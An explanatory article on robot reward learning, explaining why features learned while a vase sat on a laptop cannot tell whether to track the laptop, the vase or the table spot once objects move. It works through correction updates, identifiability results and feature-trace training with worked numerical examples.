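# How a change in the arrangement of objects misaligns the features a robot has learned from people

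## How a robot learns from people what to avoid, and what happens when the laptop is moved

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a robot infers what a person wants from a task by using the person's behaviour as evidence. The person may perform the task, choose between two performances, or push the robot's arm while it works. A program uses this evidence to score every movement the robot could make, and the robot carries out the movement with the best score. Many of the examples come from household work, because the designer of a household robot cannot foresee how each owner will want it to behave around their belongings.

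During the lessons, the objects are in particular positions, called the training arrangement. By the time the robot works on its own, somebody has often moved things, and the new positions are called the test arrangement. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) ask what should happen then. In their example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, and the person wants the cup to stay away from a laptop. During the lessons, a vase stood on top of the laptop. Someone has since moved the laptop elsewhere on the table and left the vase where it was. The robot has learned to avoid a region around the place the two objects shared, and the question is whether that region should move with the laptop or stay with the vase.

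A person watching would know that the robot should avoid the laptop rather than the vase, because coffee ruins a laptop and does little to a vase. The robot has only positions and movements to learn from. While the vase stood on the laptop, every movement away from one was also a movement away from the other, so the robot could not tell which object to avoid.

Researchers are still working on this problem. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) attributes the failure of learned rewards in new environments to spurious correlations, which are associations that held in the training data by accident. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a test with a cup next to the laptop, in which rewards learned from the robot's motion alone kept steering the arm away from where the two objects had first stood.

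### State, features and cost

The state is a list of numbers that describes the robot and its surroundings at one instant. Lourenço and colleagues use the positions of the robot's joints and of the objects on the table. A feature is a function that takes a state and returns one number for one aspect of the task. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, whose robot also carries cups past a laptop, write their laptop feature like this:

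φ(x) = max(0, L − d)

Here d is the distance to the laptop and L is the radius of an imaginary sphere around it. If the radius is 30 centimetres, for example, a cup 10 centimetres away gets the value 20, a cup 25 centimetres away gets 5, and anything outside the sphere gets 0. The robot has two more features, one for the distance from the table and one for efficiency, calculated by adding up the squared speeds along the movement.

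The cost combines the features into a single number. For each feature the program adds up the values along the whole path, multiplies the sum by a weight, and adds the results together:

C(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ stands for a path, Φ for the sum of a feature along it, and θ for the weights. A planner then searches for the path with the lowest cost. The arm takes a wide detour around the laptop if the weight on the laptop feature is large, and a shorter path closer to it if the weight is small. Many papers use a reward instead of a cost, so high values are good and the signs in their formulas are reversed. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) still uses the weighted sum.

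The formula above still works when the laptop is moved, because the laptop's position is a variable in it and the sphere moves with the laptop. But somebody had to think of laptops and write the formula, and nobody can do that for everything an owner might care about. The features in the vase example are learned instead. Each is a function that takes in the whole state, meaning the robot and every object at once, and training adjusts it until its values fit what the person showed. Lourenço and colleagues write a learned feature as φ(R, o¹, …, oᴺ), where R is the robot and each o is an object. Nothing in the training links a feature to one particular object. A label such as "distance to laptop" is the experimenter's name for the function, and the robot has no access to it.

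### Three ways of teaching and one model of the teacher

Inferring a cost from a person's behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a given reward to behaviour. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes each of the different kinds of evidence as a person's choice from a set of options.

In a comparison, the options are the two movements the person is shown, and the person says which is better. In a demonstration, the person performs the whole task, for instance by guiding the robot's slack arm by hand, and the options are all the paths the person could have taken. In a correction, the person pushes the arm while the robot is working, and the options are all the pushes the person could have given. Since a cost applies to paths, a program must first turn the push into a path. It bends the planned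 path so that the pushed point moves, the two ends stay fixed, and the stretches in between follow smoothly.

How much a robot can learn from each kind of evidence depends on the options the person had. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that walks past a rug to a goal on a small grid. One comparison rules out every set of weights under which walking on the rug is good. A demonstration also rules out those under which reaching the goal is bad. A correction doesn't show whether reaching the goal is good or bad, because every path the person could have produced by pushing the robot ends at the goal.

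People do not choose perfectly, and the usual model allows for that. It treats the person as noisily rational:

P(ξ | θ) = exp(−β C(ξ)) / Σ exp(−β C(ξ′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options ξ′ and makes the probabilities add up to one. The probability that a person produces a behaviour falls exponentially with its cost, at a rate set by β. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the lowest-cost option approaches one. Suppose the person chooses between two paths with costs of 7 and 5. At β = 1 they pick the lower-cost path about 88 per cent of the time, and at β = 0.1 about 55 per cent.

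The robot uses Bayes's rule to reverse the inference and work from behaviour to weights, giving more credibility to weights that make the observed behaviour probable and less to the others. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by showing that it follows, under a maximum-entropy assumption, for a person whose choices are on average within a fixed margin of the best. Because the model computes cost from the robot's own features, it cannot distinguish a push made for a reason outside those features from a clumsy one.

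### What a push changes

After a correction the robot has two paths to compare: the one it had planned, ξ_R, and the one the push produced, ξ_H. The standard update of the weights is

θ_new = θ − α [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

where α is a step size. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, derive it from the noisily rational model, in reward form and hence with a plus sign. They assume that the person finds the bent path better than the planned one and also wants to spend little effort on pushing. An approximation of the denominator around the planned path then leaves a likelihood that depends, as far as the weights are concerned, only on the difference between the two paths' rewards. Finally they add a bell-shaped prior centred on the present weights, which penalises large changes. The weights that score best under likelihood and prior together are those in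 the formula, and α turns out to be the variance of the prior.

This example illustrates the rule with invented numbers. Suppose the first feature is nearness to the laptop and the second is distance from the table, both with weight 1. The features add up to (5, 2) along the planned path and (3, 2) along the corrected path, so the correction changes them by (−2, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are (1.2, 1). This raises the cost of the planned path from 7 to 8 and that of the corrected path from 5 to 5.6, so the corrected path's advantage grows from 2 to 2.4. The robot plans the rest of its movement with the new weights.

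Learning weights has an advantage over copying the push because what the robot learns also applies in places where the person never corrected it. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a robot has two obstacles ahead. The person pushes it away from the nearer one, and its new plan keeps a greater distance from both.

The rule can also respond to parts of a correction that the person did not intend. Someone who presses the arm down towards the table may tilt the cup a little, and the update then changes the weight on tilt as well. Losey and colleagues therefore tested a variant that changes only the weight of the feature the person most likely had in mind. Ngui and colleagues point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture.

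Both versions of the rule change only the weights, so a wrong feature stays wrong however often the person pushes. Suppose the laptop feature still has its high values around the laptop's old spot, and the planned path now runs over the laptop in its new position. The person pushes the arm aside. Neither the planned path nor the corrected one comes near the old spot, so the laptop feature adds up to 0 on both, the difference is 0, and its weight does not change. Lourenço and colleagues got this result in their simulation of a seven-jointed arm, where the sums of both learned features near the laptop's new position were zero before and after the push.

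The result can be worse if the push also lifts the cup. Suppose the weights again start at (1, 1) and the sums go from (0, 2) to (0, 3). The rule lowers the second weight to 0.9, so the robot now carries the cup somewhat higher above the table, which nobody asked for, and its path still crosses the laptop. No other choice of weights would have helped. A larger weight on the laptop feature widens the detour around an empty patch of table, and a weight of zero removes that detour without creating one where the laptop now lies.

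Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues show the same kind of error in a robot whose only feature was the distance to the table. A person pushed the arm to keep a mug upright. With β fixed, the robot treated the pushes as corrections to that distance, changed the feature's weight, and produced a path that oscillated. Their remedy is to estimate β from each push and have the robot learn little when β is low. This protects the weights, but the robot still does not learn to keep the mug upright.

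### The person's representation and the robot's

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account of such failures. Neither the person nor the robot has the full state of the world. The person relies on sight and hearing, while the robot relies on joint angles, camera images or estimates of where the objects are. The person uses their observations to form a representation of what matters for the task, φ_H, and ignores the rest. The robot has its own representation, φ_R, which may be a set of features like the ones above. The person judges and acts based on φ_H, but the robot interprets their actions as if they were based on φ_R. If the two representations differ, the robot can infer the wrong reward even when the person behaves sensibly.

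In the laptop example, the person pushes because the cup is above a laptop, but the robot's representation does not capture the cup's position relative to the laptop.

Bobu, Peng and colleagues also propose a measure of how well two representations agree:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

For every sequence of states, the first term combines the robot's features in fixed proportions, given by F, and measures how far the result is from the person's representation. F must be a single linear transformation because a more complicated one would take too much human data to learn. The last term adds a penalty of λ for each of the robot's features, so a representation full of irrelevant features scores badly even if it also contains the relevant ones. The formula covers three of the paper's four requirements: the representation should contain what matters, leave out what does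 not, and be easy to recover from human input. The fourth, that people should be able to understand the representation, largely follows from how easily the robot's features translate into the person's.

The sum covers all states, which matters most when the laptop is moved. While the vase stands on the laptop, a feature that follows the vase and one that follows the laptop can have the same values, so a score that used only those states would rate them equally good. The sum also includes states in which the laptop is somewhere else, and there their values differ. Whether a feature is misaligned therefore depends on arrangements the robot may never have encountered. Bobu, Peng and colleagues admit that they have no practical method for solving the optimisation, so the formula serves as a definition of the goal.

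A large neural network that learns the cost directly from raw observations, without separate features, needs a great deal of varied data, which is hard to collect when people must supply it. Like learned features, it can also pick up accidental associations. Bobu, Peng and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which learned feature sets had a third of the alignment error of raw input, but this advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy.

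### A missing feature and a feature that no longer holds

When no weights can explain a person's push, the robot may lack the relevant feature altogether, or it may have the feature but compute wrong values for it in the new arrangement, as happens when the laptop is moved. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues simulated the first case with a demonstration that kept the cup away from the person's body, for a robot that had features only for efficiency, the table and the laptop. The robot ended up spreading its probabilities almost evenly over all the weights.

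*Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, a short 2022 position paper by Bobu and Peng, already called for robots to tell these cases apart, so that a robot with a badly learned feature would ask for more data on that feature instead of starting a new one. Methods at the time did not make this distinction. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) had introduced a way to teach a robot a missing feature. The person guides the arm from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak, and the robot learns a new function from these movements. A robot that has only this method will also use it when the laptop is moved.

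The robot then learns a second laptop feature, fitted to the second arrangement, and needs a third after the next move. Lourenço and colleagues object that the set of features grows without limit and that the surplus leads to spurious correlations and wrong learning later on. For example, suppose each feature stays tied to the spot where the laptop lay when the person taught it. The old features keep their weights, so the arm goes on avoiding places the laptop has left. Lowering those weights would help for now but do harm when the laptop returns, because one fixed set of weights cannot switch features on and off according to where the laptop is. If the laptop is placed between two earlier positions, where both features respond, one push raises both weights and the robot counts a single preference twice. The person also has to teach the same preference again after every rearrangement.

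Lourenço and colleagues argue this point without measuring it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* provides some indirect evidence, using a system that edits a robot's features in response to spoken or written corrections. It sorts faulty representations into incomplete ones, ones that track irrelevant things, and ones that track something at the wrong level of generality, such as laptops when the person means all electronics. One method in its experiments could only add features. In a small grid world, on a scale from 0 (worst possible behaviour) to 1 (best), that method scored 1.00 when a feature was missing, 0.95 when the only fault was a superfluous feature, and 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. Adding features therefore worked poorly when a feature had the wrong scope, while one superfluous feature did little harm by itself. The experiment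 varied which kinds of object a feature covered, so it provides little evidence about how a robot would perform with five outdated laptop features.

Lourenço and colleagues propose instead keeping the existing feature and shifting it along with the object it follows. This requires knowing that the feature exists, and a robot could also make the opposite mistake of shifting an old feature when it needs a new one. Suppose the laptop has moved, and the person pushes the arm away because it came too close to her face. A robot that attributes every unexplained push to the last rearrangement would adjust its laptop feature and still have no feature for the distance to her face.

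## Why one arrangement cannot show which object matters

When the vase is on the laptop, a feature can return the right number for every cup position during the lessons and still track the wrong object afterwards. Giving more lessons or rearranging the objects does not always prevent this.

### Three functions that fit the same lessons

The following example is illustrative. Positions on the table are pairs of coordinates in metres, and during the lessons the laptop and the vase both stand at (0.40, 0.00). The person has in mind the same laptop feature as before, with a radius of 0.3 metres: φ = max(0.3 − d, 0), where d is the distance from the end effector, the hand of the robot arm, to the laptop. Suppose the robot learns a function with exactly these values. That function could measure d from the laptop, from the vase, or from the point (0.40, 0.00) on the table, whatever stands there.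 Then somebody moves the laptop to (0.00, 0.40), and later the vase to (0.00, −0.40). The three candidates return these values:

| Arrangement | End effector | Laptop | Vase | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (0.40, 0.10) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Laptop moved | (0.10, 0.40) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Laptop moved | (0.40, 0.10) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Vase moved too | (0.10, −0.40) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Vase moved too | (0.40, 0.10) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

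After the laptop moves, only the laptop candidate responds when the cup is 10 centimetres from the laptop. The other two still keep the cup away from the laptop's old position, and they agree with each other everywhere until the vase moves too.

Moving the laptop and the vase to two different new places achieves the same result in one rearrangement. Moving both to the same new place separates them from the original spot, but not from each other. If the two objects had stood well apart from the start, the lessons could have shown that the laptop mattered rather than the vase. They still could not have separated the laptop from the spot underneath it, because an object stays in one place throughout a single arrangement.

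Any of the three could be what the person wants. Someone might well want hot coffee kept away from one end of the table because a child usually sits there, and their demonstrations would look the same.

More demonstrations in the old arrangement do not help the robot choose among the three candidates. Each path there has the same cost under all three, so each demonstration also has the same probability under all three. If the robot initially assigns the candidates equal probabilities, they stay equal however many demonstrations it receives.

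Weighted averages of the candidates also fit. An equal average of the laptop and vase candidates returns 0.2 at (0.40, 0.10) during the lessons. After the laptop has moved, this average returns 0.1 near each object, so the robot takes too little care around the laptop and avoids the vase for no reason.

Some errors remain even after lessons in a second arrangement. For example, the function laptop + ½ (vase − spot) is correct both before and after the laptop moves, because the term in brackets is zero as long as the vase stays on its spot. When the vase moves, the function returns 0.1 beside the vase and −0.1 beside the empty spot. The robot seeks a low cost, so it now prefers to carry the cup near the empty spot.

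Lourenço and colleagues observe that generalising such features depends heavily on large training sets with different object positions.

### How a neural network treats an object that never moves

A robot usually learns a feature as a neural network rather than choosing it from a short list of candidates. Here the network computes the feature from the coordinates of the end effector, the laptop and the vase. Each unit in its first layer multiplies every input by a number, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the result on. The multipliers are also called weights, but they are part of the feature and separate from the weights θ in the cost.

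One unit and one coordinate are enough to show the problem. Let the unit compute

z = x + v · x_L + b

where x is the end effector's left-right coordinate, x_L is the laptop's, v is the weight on the laptop's coordinate and b is the bias. In every lesson x_L is 0.40, so v · x_L is a constant and acts as part of the bias. Suppose the lessons require z to be zero when the end effector is above the laptop. Then 0.40v + b must equal −0.40, and infinitely many pairs of v and b satisfy this. If the laptop moves to 0.10, three of those pairs behave as follows:

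| v | b | Where z is zero after the move |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.10, above the laptop |
| 0 | −0.40 | 0.40, at the old spot |
| 1 | −0.80 | 0.70, as far again in the opposite direction |

The lessons do not determine which pair the network learns. In plain gradient descent, the basic training method, each step changes a weight in proportion to an error signal multiplied by that weight's input. The bias's input is always 1 and v's input, the laptop's left-right coordinate, is always 0.40, so v changes by 0.40 times as much as the bias. The laptop's other coordinate is 0.00 in every lesson, so its weight keeps the random value it had before training. If the programmer had measured positions from another corner of the table, both weights would have ended with different values, even with the same lessons.

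Common additions to the training method change what the robot learns but don't show which object matters. Weight decay shrinks all weights a little at every step, which pulls unneeded weights towards zero and favours the fixed spot. Many programs also subtract from each input its average over the training data. A constant input then becomes 0 in every lesson, so training never fits its weights to the data.

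Even if the network is given the end effector's position relative to each object, it cannot learn from one arrangement which object matters. Because the objects stay in place during the lessons, the position relative to the laptop, the position relative to the vase and the position on the table differ only by constants. The lessons determine the sum of the weights on these three inputs but not how the sum is divided among them. If training divides it equally and the laptop then moves from (0.40, 0.00) to (0.00, 0.40), the region that the robot avoids moves a third of the way, to about (0.27, 0.13), where there is no object.

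### Unvisited positions and narrow concepts

A learned feature can also be wrong because the end effector has reached a part of the table that it never visited during the lessons. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, point out that many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations. Someone who carries a cup around a laptop may also keep the cup upright or follow a curved path, and the robot could mistake either for the purpose. For people teaching a single feature by guiding the arm, the paper recommends moving it away from the laptop in all directions and starting at different heights.

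That advice produces good coverage of robot positions, and more lessons in the same arrangement can fill any gaps. But those lessons cannot cover other positions of an object that never moves. In the example, the end effector visited (0.40, 0.10) during the lessons, but only with the laptop in its original position. Once the laptop has gone, the laptop candidate and the vase candidate still give different values there.

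The robot can also learn a concept too narrowly, such as laptops instead of all electronics. This is a separate problem, and it can occur even if the feature tracks the laptop perfectly wherever it is on the table.

### The same confusion in earlier experiments

Researchers have seen agents in computer games learn to head for a place instead of an object. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on game levels with a coin at the far end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still jump over obstacles, so it had kept its skill but used it to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was correct throughout, and the error arose in the learned behaviour. A robot with a misaligned feature has an error one step earlier, in its cost function, so even a perfect planner will choose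 the wrong path.

Tien, He and colleagues studied that earlier step in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) by training reward functions on comparisons between movements in simulated tasks. Some of these functions predicted new comparisons of the same kind very well but still produced poor behaviour when an agent optimised them. Inputs that correlated with the preferences without influencing them made the problem worse. Good predictions on held-out data from the training arrangement are therefore weak evidence that a feature is right. In the laptop example, all three candidates would pass such a test without error.

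### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to rule out wrong reward weights. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the person answers without error. They consider two environments that share the features and the true weights but allow different paths. If no combination of feature differences between paths in the first environment can reproduce the difference between some two paths in the second, then some wrong weights agree with every possible answer in the first environment but fail in the second.

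The theorem applies to the example if the three candidates count as three features, in the order laptop, vase, spot. The person's weights are (1, 0, 0). In the training arrangement, all three features have the same total along any given path, so the difference between two paths has the form (c, c, c). Adding (−2, 1, 1) to the weights changes the difference in cost by −2c + c + c, which is zero, and so does adding any multiple of it. Adding half of it gives the weights (0, ½, ½), which place no weight on the laptop but result in the same ranking of all paths as the person's weights.

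The proof constructs the wrong weights in the same way. It takes a difference that is available only in the second environment, removes the part that the first environment can reproduce, and adds a multiple of the rest to the true weights. The multiple must be large enough to reverse a choice. Suppose that, after the laptop has moved, one path passes over the laptop with sums (5, 0, 0) and another passes over the vase with sums (0, 4, 4). The person prefers the path over the vase. A robot with half of the weight on the laptop also chooses that path, because its cost is 2 and the cost of the path over the laptop is 2.5. With only 0.4 on the laptop, the path over the vase has a cost of 2.4 and the path over the laptop has a cost of 2, so the robot carries the cup over the laptop. A partly misaligned feature can give the right result in one situation and the wrong one in another.

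Within one environment, the kind of feedback affects how much the range of possible weights narrows. In the paper's example, demonstrations left the smallest range after five queries of each kind, because each demonstration implies that the person rejected many alternatives. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the smallest range. A comparison can involve any two paths, while a correction involves only paths that begin in the same state. But the theorem also applies to comparisons, because it covers every pair of paths that the environment allows.

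Feedback is more informative in some environments than in others. Larian and colleagues show two small grids with white and grey squares in different layouts. Feedback from one grid determines the weights well enough for both, while feedback from the other leaves weights that fail in the first. One arrangement can therefore be enough when the features are known and the arrangement happens to be informative. In the laptop example, no single arrangement is enough, because the spot is also a possible feature and, within one arrangement, always coincides with the object on it.

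They also tested whether the learned rewards transferred to layouts the learner had not seen. In each of two simulated domains, they generated 50 layouts and held out 10. Their program chose layouts that ruled out many wrong weights, then chose feedback within them. In the simpler domain, the resulting rewards produced optimal behaviour on all held-out layouts, with feedback from about four to seven layouts on average. The same amount of feedback, spread at random, gave worse results. Both methods used several layouts, so this comparison measures the value of choosing them well. The experiment had no condition with a single layout. The program also used the true reward to make its choices, whereas a person teaching a household robot could only approximate that reward.

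An older paper, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), studies a robot that cannot choose its environments. The robot works for a person with lasting preferences on a series of tasks that may differ in starting positions, dynamics and goals. It proposes a behaviour for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only when the proposal is clearly worse than the best behaviour. If all options in an environment score the same in some direction of the weights, the robot may never learn the weights in that direction. In the laptop example, laptop minus vase is such a direction as long as the two objects stand together.

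Not knowing the weights does no harm while the same task repeats, because the robot can copy the demonstration. It makes a mistake only when a new task depends on what it does not know, and then the person's demonstration supplies some of the missing information. The paper proves that the number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

where d is the number of features and ε is the largest loss that the person tolerates. With three features and a tolerance of 0.1 on the paper's normalised scale, this comes to about 100 mistakes. The formula guarantees that the mistakes will end, but it allows far more of them than an owner would accept around a laptop.

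### Changed dynamics and moved objects

Much of the theory concerns changes in dynamics, the rule that determines which state follows from an action. A heavier cup or a slippery table changes the dynamics and leaves the laptop where it was. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that an observer knows exactly how often a noisily rational person chooses each action in each state. Even then, many rewards explain the behaviour in one environment. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

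f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly the observed choices. Here π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, λ sets how random the choices are, γ is the discount factor, by which rewards count less with every step into the future, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The sum runs over all possible next states.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 500 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the observer learns only 4 independent numbers per state, or 400 in all, which is 100 too few to determine the rewards. The observer cannot separate the immediate value of an action from the value of the states it leads to.

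A second environment helps because T appears in the formula, so the same reward must fit the person's choices under two different rules of movement. Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails if some v in the first environment and another in the second change the reward identically. Moving the laptop and the vase together fails similarly, because the new arrangement still doesn't show which of the two objects matters.

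This result does not solve the laptop problem. Suppose a laboratory repeats the lessons with a heavier cup, and the robot recovers the reward perfectly for every position of its arm. The laptop, vase and spot candidates all have the same values at those positions, so they all match the recovered reward. The theorem does not cover a laptop placed elsewhere, because it requires knowledge of the person's choices in every state. The paper meets this requirement by assuming that actions can lead from any state to any other. That assumption fails here, because carrying a cup never moves the laptop.

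*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, with fixed dynamics and starting conditions, behaviour determines a reward only up to changes of the kind that v introduces and arbitrary changes in situations the person never reaches. If the state includes the objects' positions, the person never reaches any situation with the laptop in a new place. A robot therefore needs a further assumption to carry a reward over to those situations, for example that the feature depends on the distance to one object.

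*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of moved objects. Its definition of dynamics includes the starting state, and it lists the initial placement of objects as something a robotics laboratory can easily vary. Assuming a reward that is linear in known features, the paper proves that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from directions of the weights that no training environment reveals, and more demonstrations in the same environments do not reduce it. For the robot that learned with the vase on the laptop, the difference between the weights on the vase and the laptop is one such direction.

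Villin and colleagues tested each method in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations, then measured its worst loss in 1,000 new environments. When the ten training environments all differed from one another to a similar degree, inverse reinforcement learning in one of them had a loss of 18.18 on the paper's scale. Using all ten in turn reduced this to 3.15. When the differences were uneven, the same change reduced the loss only from 24.36 to 19.59, because many of the environments gave the same information. A program that chose the most informative environment each time reduced the loss to 12.63.

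These figures show that variety can help more than repetition, but they do not measure the effect of moving a laptop. The reward in these experiments was a table with a separate value for every state and every action, and it stayed the same in all environments. In a further test with mazes, the walls changed between mazes while the goals stayed in place. This kind of reward is tied to fixed places, so the robot never had to find out whether the reward should move with an object.

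## Teaching a feature with the objects in several positions

A robot can learn that a feature moves with the laptop only if the laptop moves during the lessons. This is practical only if each lesson is short. Lessons are short in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, by Bobu, Tomlin and their co-authors, where each one is a single guided movement of the robot's arm. The person teaches one feature at a time, and the robot works out the weights afterwards. Bobu and colleagues later extended the method to robots that start with no features.

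### From guided movements to pairs of states

Bobu and colleagues ask people to teach a feature through feature traces rather than by directly giving its value in many different states, because people are unreliable at putting numbers on their preferences and a neural network would need a very large set of those numbers. To teach the laptop feature, the person places the end effector directly above the centre of the laptop and guides it away until the distance feels safe, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. The robot assumes that the feature falls along each trace from its highest value to its lowest. Someone who wants to start where the feature is at half strength can add a percentage.

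Traces contain information that demonstrations lack. In a good demonstration, the cup never passes over the laptop, so the robot gets no examples of states with a high feature value. A trace starts with such a state. It also orders all its states by that value, while a demonstration shows only that the path as a whole was good.

The program pairs each state in a trace with every later state, so a trace of m states gives m(m − 1)/2 ordered pairs. For example, a trace of five states gives 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. Traces in the extended study averaged 31 states, and a trace of that length gives 465 pairs. Ten such traces, each from one movement of the arm, give 4,650 pairs.

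The program also pairs the start of each trace with the starts of all the other traces, and does the same with the ends. Ten traces give 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends.

### The two losses

Training adjusts the network to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Both kinds of pair use the same formula for the probability that state s has a higher feature value than state s′:

P(s ≻ s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′))

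For the ordered pairs, in which s comes earlier in the trace than s′, the loss is

L_ord = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′)

If the network gives both states the same value, the probability is 0.5 and the pair adds 0.69 to the loss. The pair adds 0.13 if the earlier state's value is higher by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2. Training therefore pushes the network to give lower values to later states in each trace.

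The ordering loss does not require different traces to start or end at the same value. A second loss, over the pairs of starts and the pairs of ends, does this:

L_equiv = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

It is smallest when the two values are equal. A pair then adds 1.39, and a difference of 2 in either direction raises this to 2.25. The total is

L = L_ord + λ L_equiv

where λ sets the balance between the two. Because the ordered pairs are so much more numerous, training can settle on a function whose starting values differ widely from trace to trace. To prevent this, Bobu and colleagues added extra copies of each start and end pair and set λ to 10. Their network had two layers of 64 units, and they rescaled its output so that the weights of different features in the cost would be comparable.

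The robot then needs only a few demonstrations to learn the weights. It uses the same rule as for a push, but compares the feature sums of the paths it would plan itself with the average sums of the demonstrations, instead of with the sums of the corrected path. If the lesson began because the robot was pushed during its work and its features could not explain the push, the robot starts the new feature at a weight of zero and then applies the rule to that push.

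### What the losses require when the laptop moves

The laptop stays in place during a trace, so the ordering loss only compares states from the same arrangement. The equivalence loss connects the arrangements by requiring the feature's value above the laptop in one position to equal its value above the laptop in another.

Even so, moving the laptop does not always rule out a feature that is tied to places. Suppose the laptop is first at (0.40, 0.00) and then 70 centimetres away at (−0.30, 0.00), and each trace is 30 centimetres long. A function could have high values around both places, wherever the laptop is. No trace in one arrangement comes near the other place, so this function has exactly the same losses as the correct feature. A robot that learned it would always avoid both places, and would carry coffee over the laptop if the laptop were in a third place.

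A shorter move prevents this. Suppose the laptop and the vase again start together at (0.40, 0.00). The person gives some traces there, then moves the laptop 30 centimetres to (0.10, 0.00) and puts the vase at (0.10, 0.30). Two of the new traces start above the laptop. One ends above the old spot and the other above the vase. Along them, the three candidates from the previous section have these values at the start and the end:

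| New trace | Laptop | Vase | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the laptop to the old spot | 0.3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.3 |
| From the laptop to the vase | 0.3 → 0 | 0 → 0.3 | 0 → 0 |

Only the laptop candidate decreases along both traces. The function with two high regions also fails, because the old spot had a high value before and must now have a low one, and a function that ignores the laptop's position cannot give the same spot two values. Making the traces longer would be a worse solution, because the robot takes the end of a trace to be the distance at which the person stops caring.

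The second position also determines v and b in the one-unit example from the previous section. The unit must be zero above the laptop at 0.40 and at 0.10, so 0.40 + 0.40v + b = 0 and 0.10 + 0.10v + b = 0. The only solution is v = −1 and b = 0, which makes the unit's zero move with the laptop. The weight on the laptop's other coordinate is still arbitrary, because that coordinate was 0.00 both times. Even a single unit therefore needs three laptop positions that do not lie on one line. A network with many units needs more, because it can behave differently between the positions it was trained on.

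### Six features on a seven-jointed arm

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with seven joints. An expert, meaning someone who knew how the algorithm worked, gave traces for six features:

| Feature | Where the value is high | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Far above the table | 20 |
| Coffee | Where the cup is tilted or upside down | 20 |
| Laptop | Within 30 cm of the laptop, measured horizontally | 20 |
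| Test laptop location | The same, but with the laptop in a new position for the test | 40 |
| Proxemics | Near the person, and three times as far out in front as at the sides | 20 |
| Between objects | Within 20 cm of two objects and, less strongly, between them | 40 |

The network received 27 numbers: three coordinates for each of the seven joints and for each of two objects. For the coffee feature, it received the orientation of the end effector instead. The researchers compared the learned values with the true ones in 10,000 states, sampled evenly from everything the arm could reach, so many of these states were far from any trace. They divided the mean squared error by that of an untrained network, so an untrained network scores 1.0. For each number of traces, they repeated the training ten times with different random selections.

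Networks trained on all the traces had small errors compared with untrained networks, and the errors generally fell as the number of traces rose. Four traces were enough for good results on the table and laptop features, but the feature for the space between two objects needed more. With ten traces, the network learned that feature's general shape but missed the detail. It recovered the detail when the researchers reduced the input to the nine coordinates of the end effector and the two objects.

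For the "test laptop location" feature, the expert gave traces with the laptop in various positions, each starting above the middle of the laptop and moving away to the desired distance. The researchers then tested the feature with the laptop in a place where it had not been during the lessons. With ten traces, the learned values closely resembled the true ones for most of the six features. The only exception the researchers name is the space between two objects. So a network that receives only coordinates can learn to account for a laptop's new position.

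Teaching the feature with the laptop in several positions took more traces. Four traces worked well for the laptop that stayed put, while the researchers classed the moved laptop as a complex feature and collected 40 traces for it, twice the usual number. This is a fair sign of the extra effort, but the researchers did not measure the minimum needed. Their significance tests pool all six features, so there is no separate result for the moved laptop. They also don't report how many positions the expert used or how far the test position was from the nearest of them. This matters because a new position in the middle of the old ones is much easier than one at the far end of the table.

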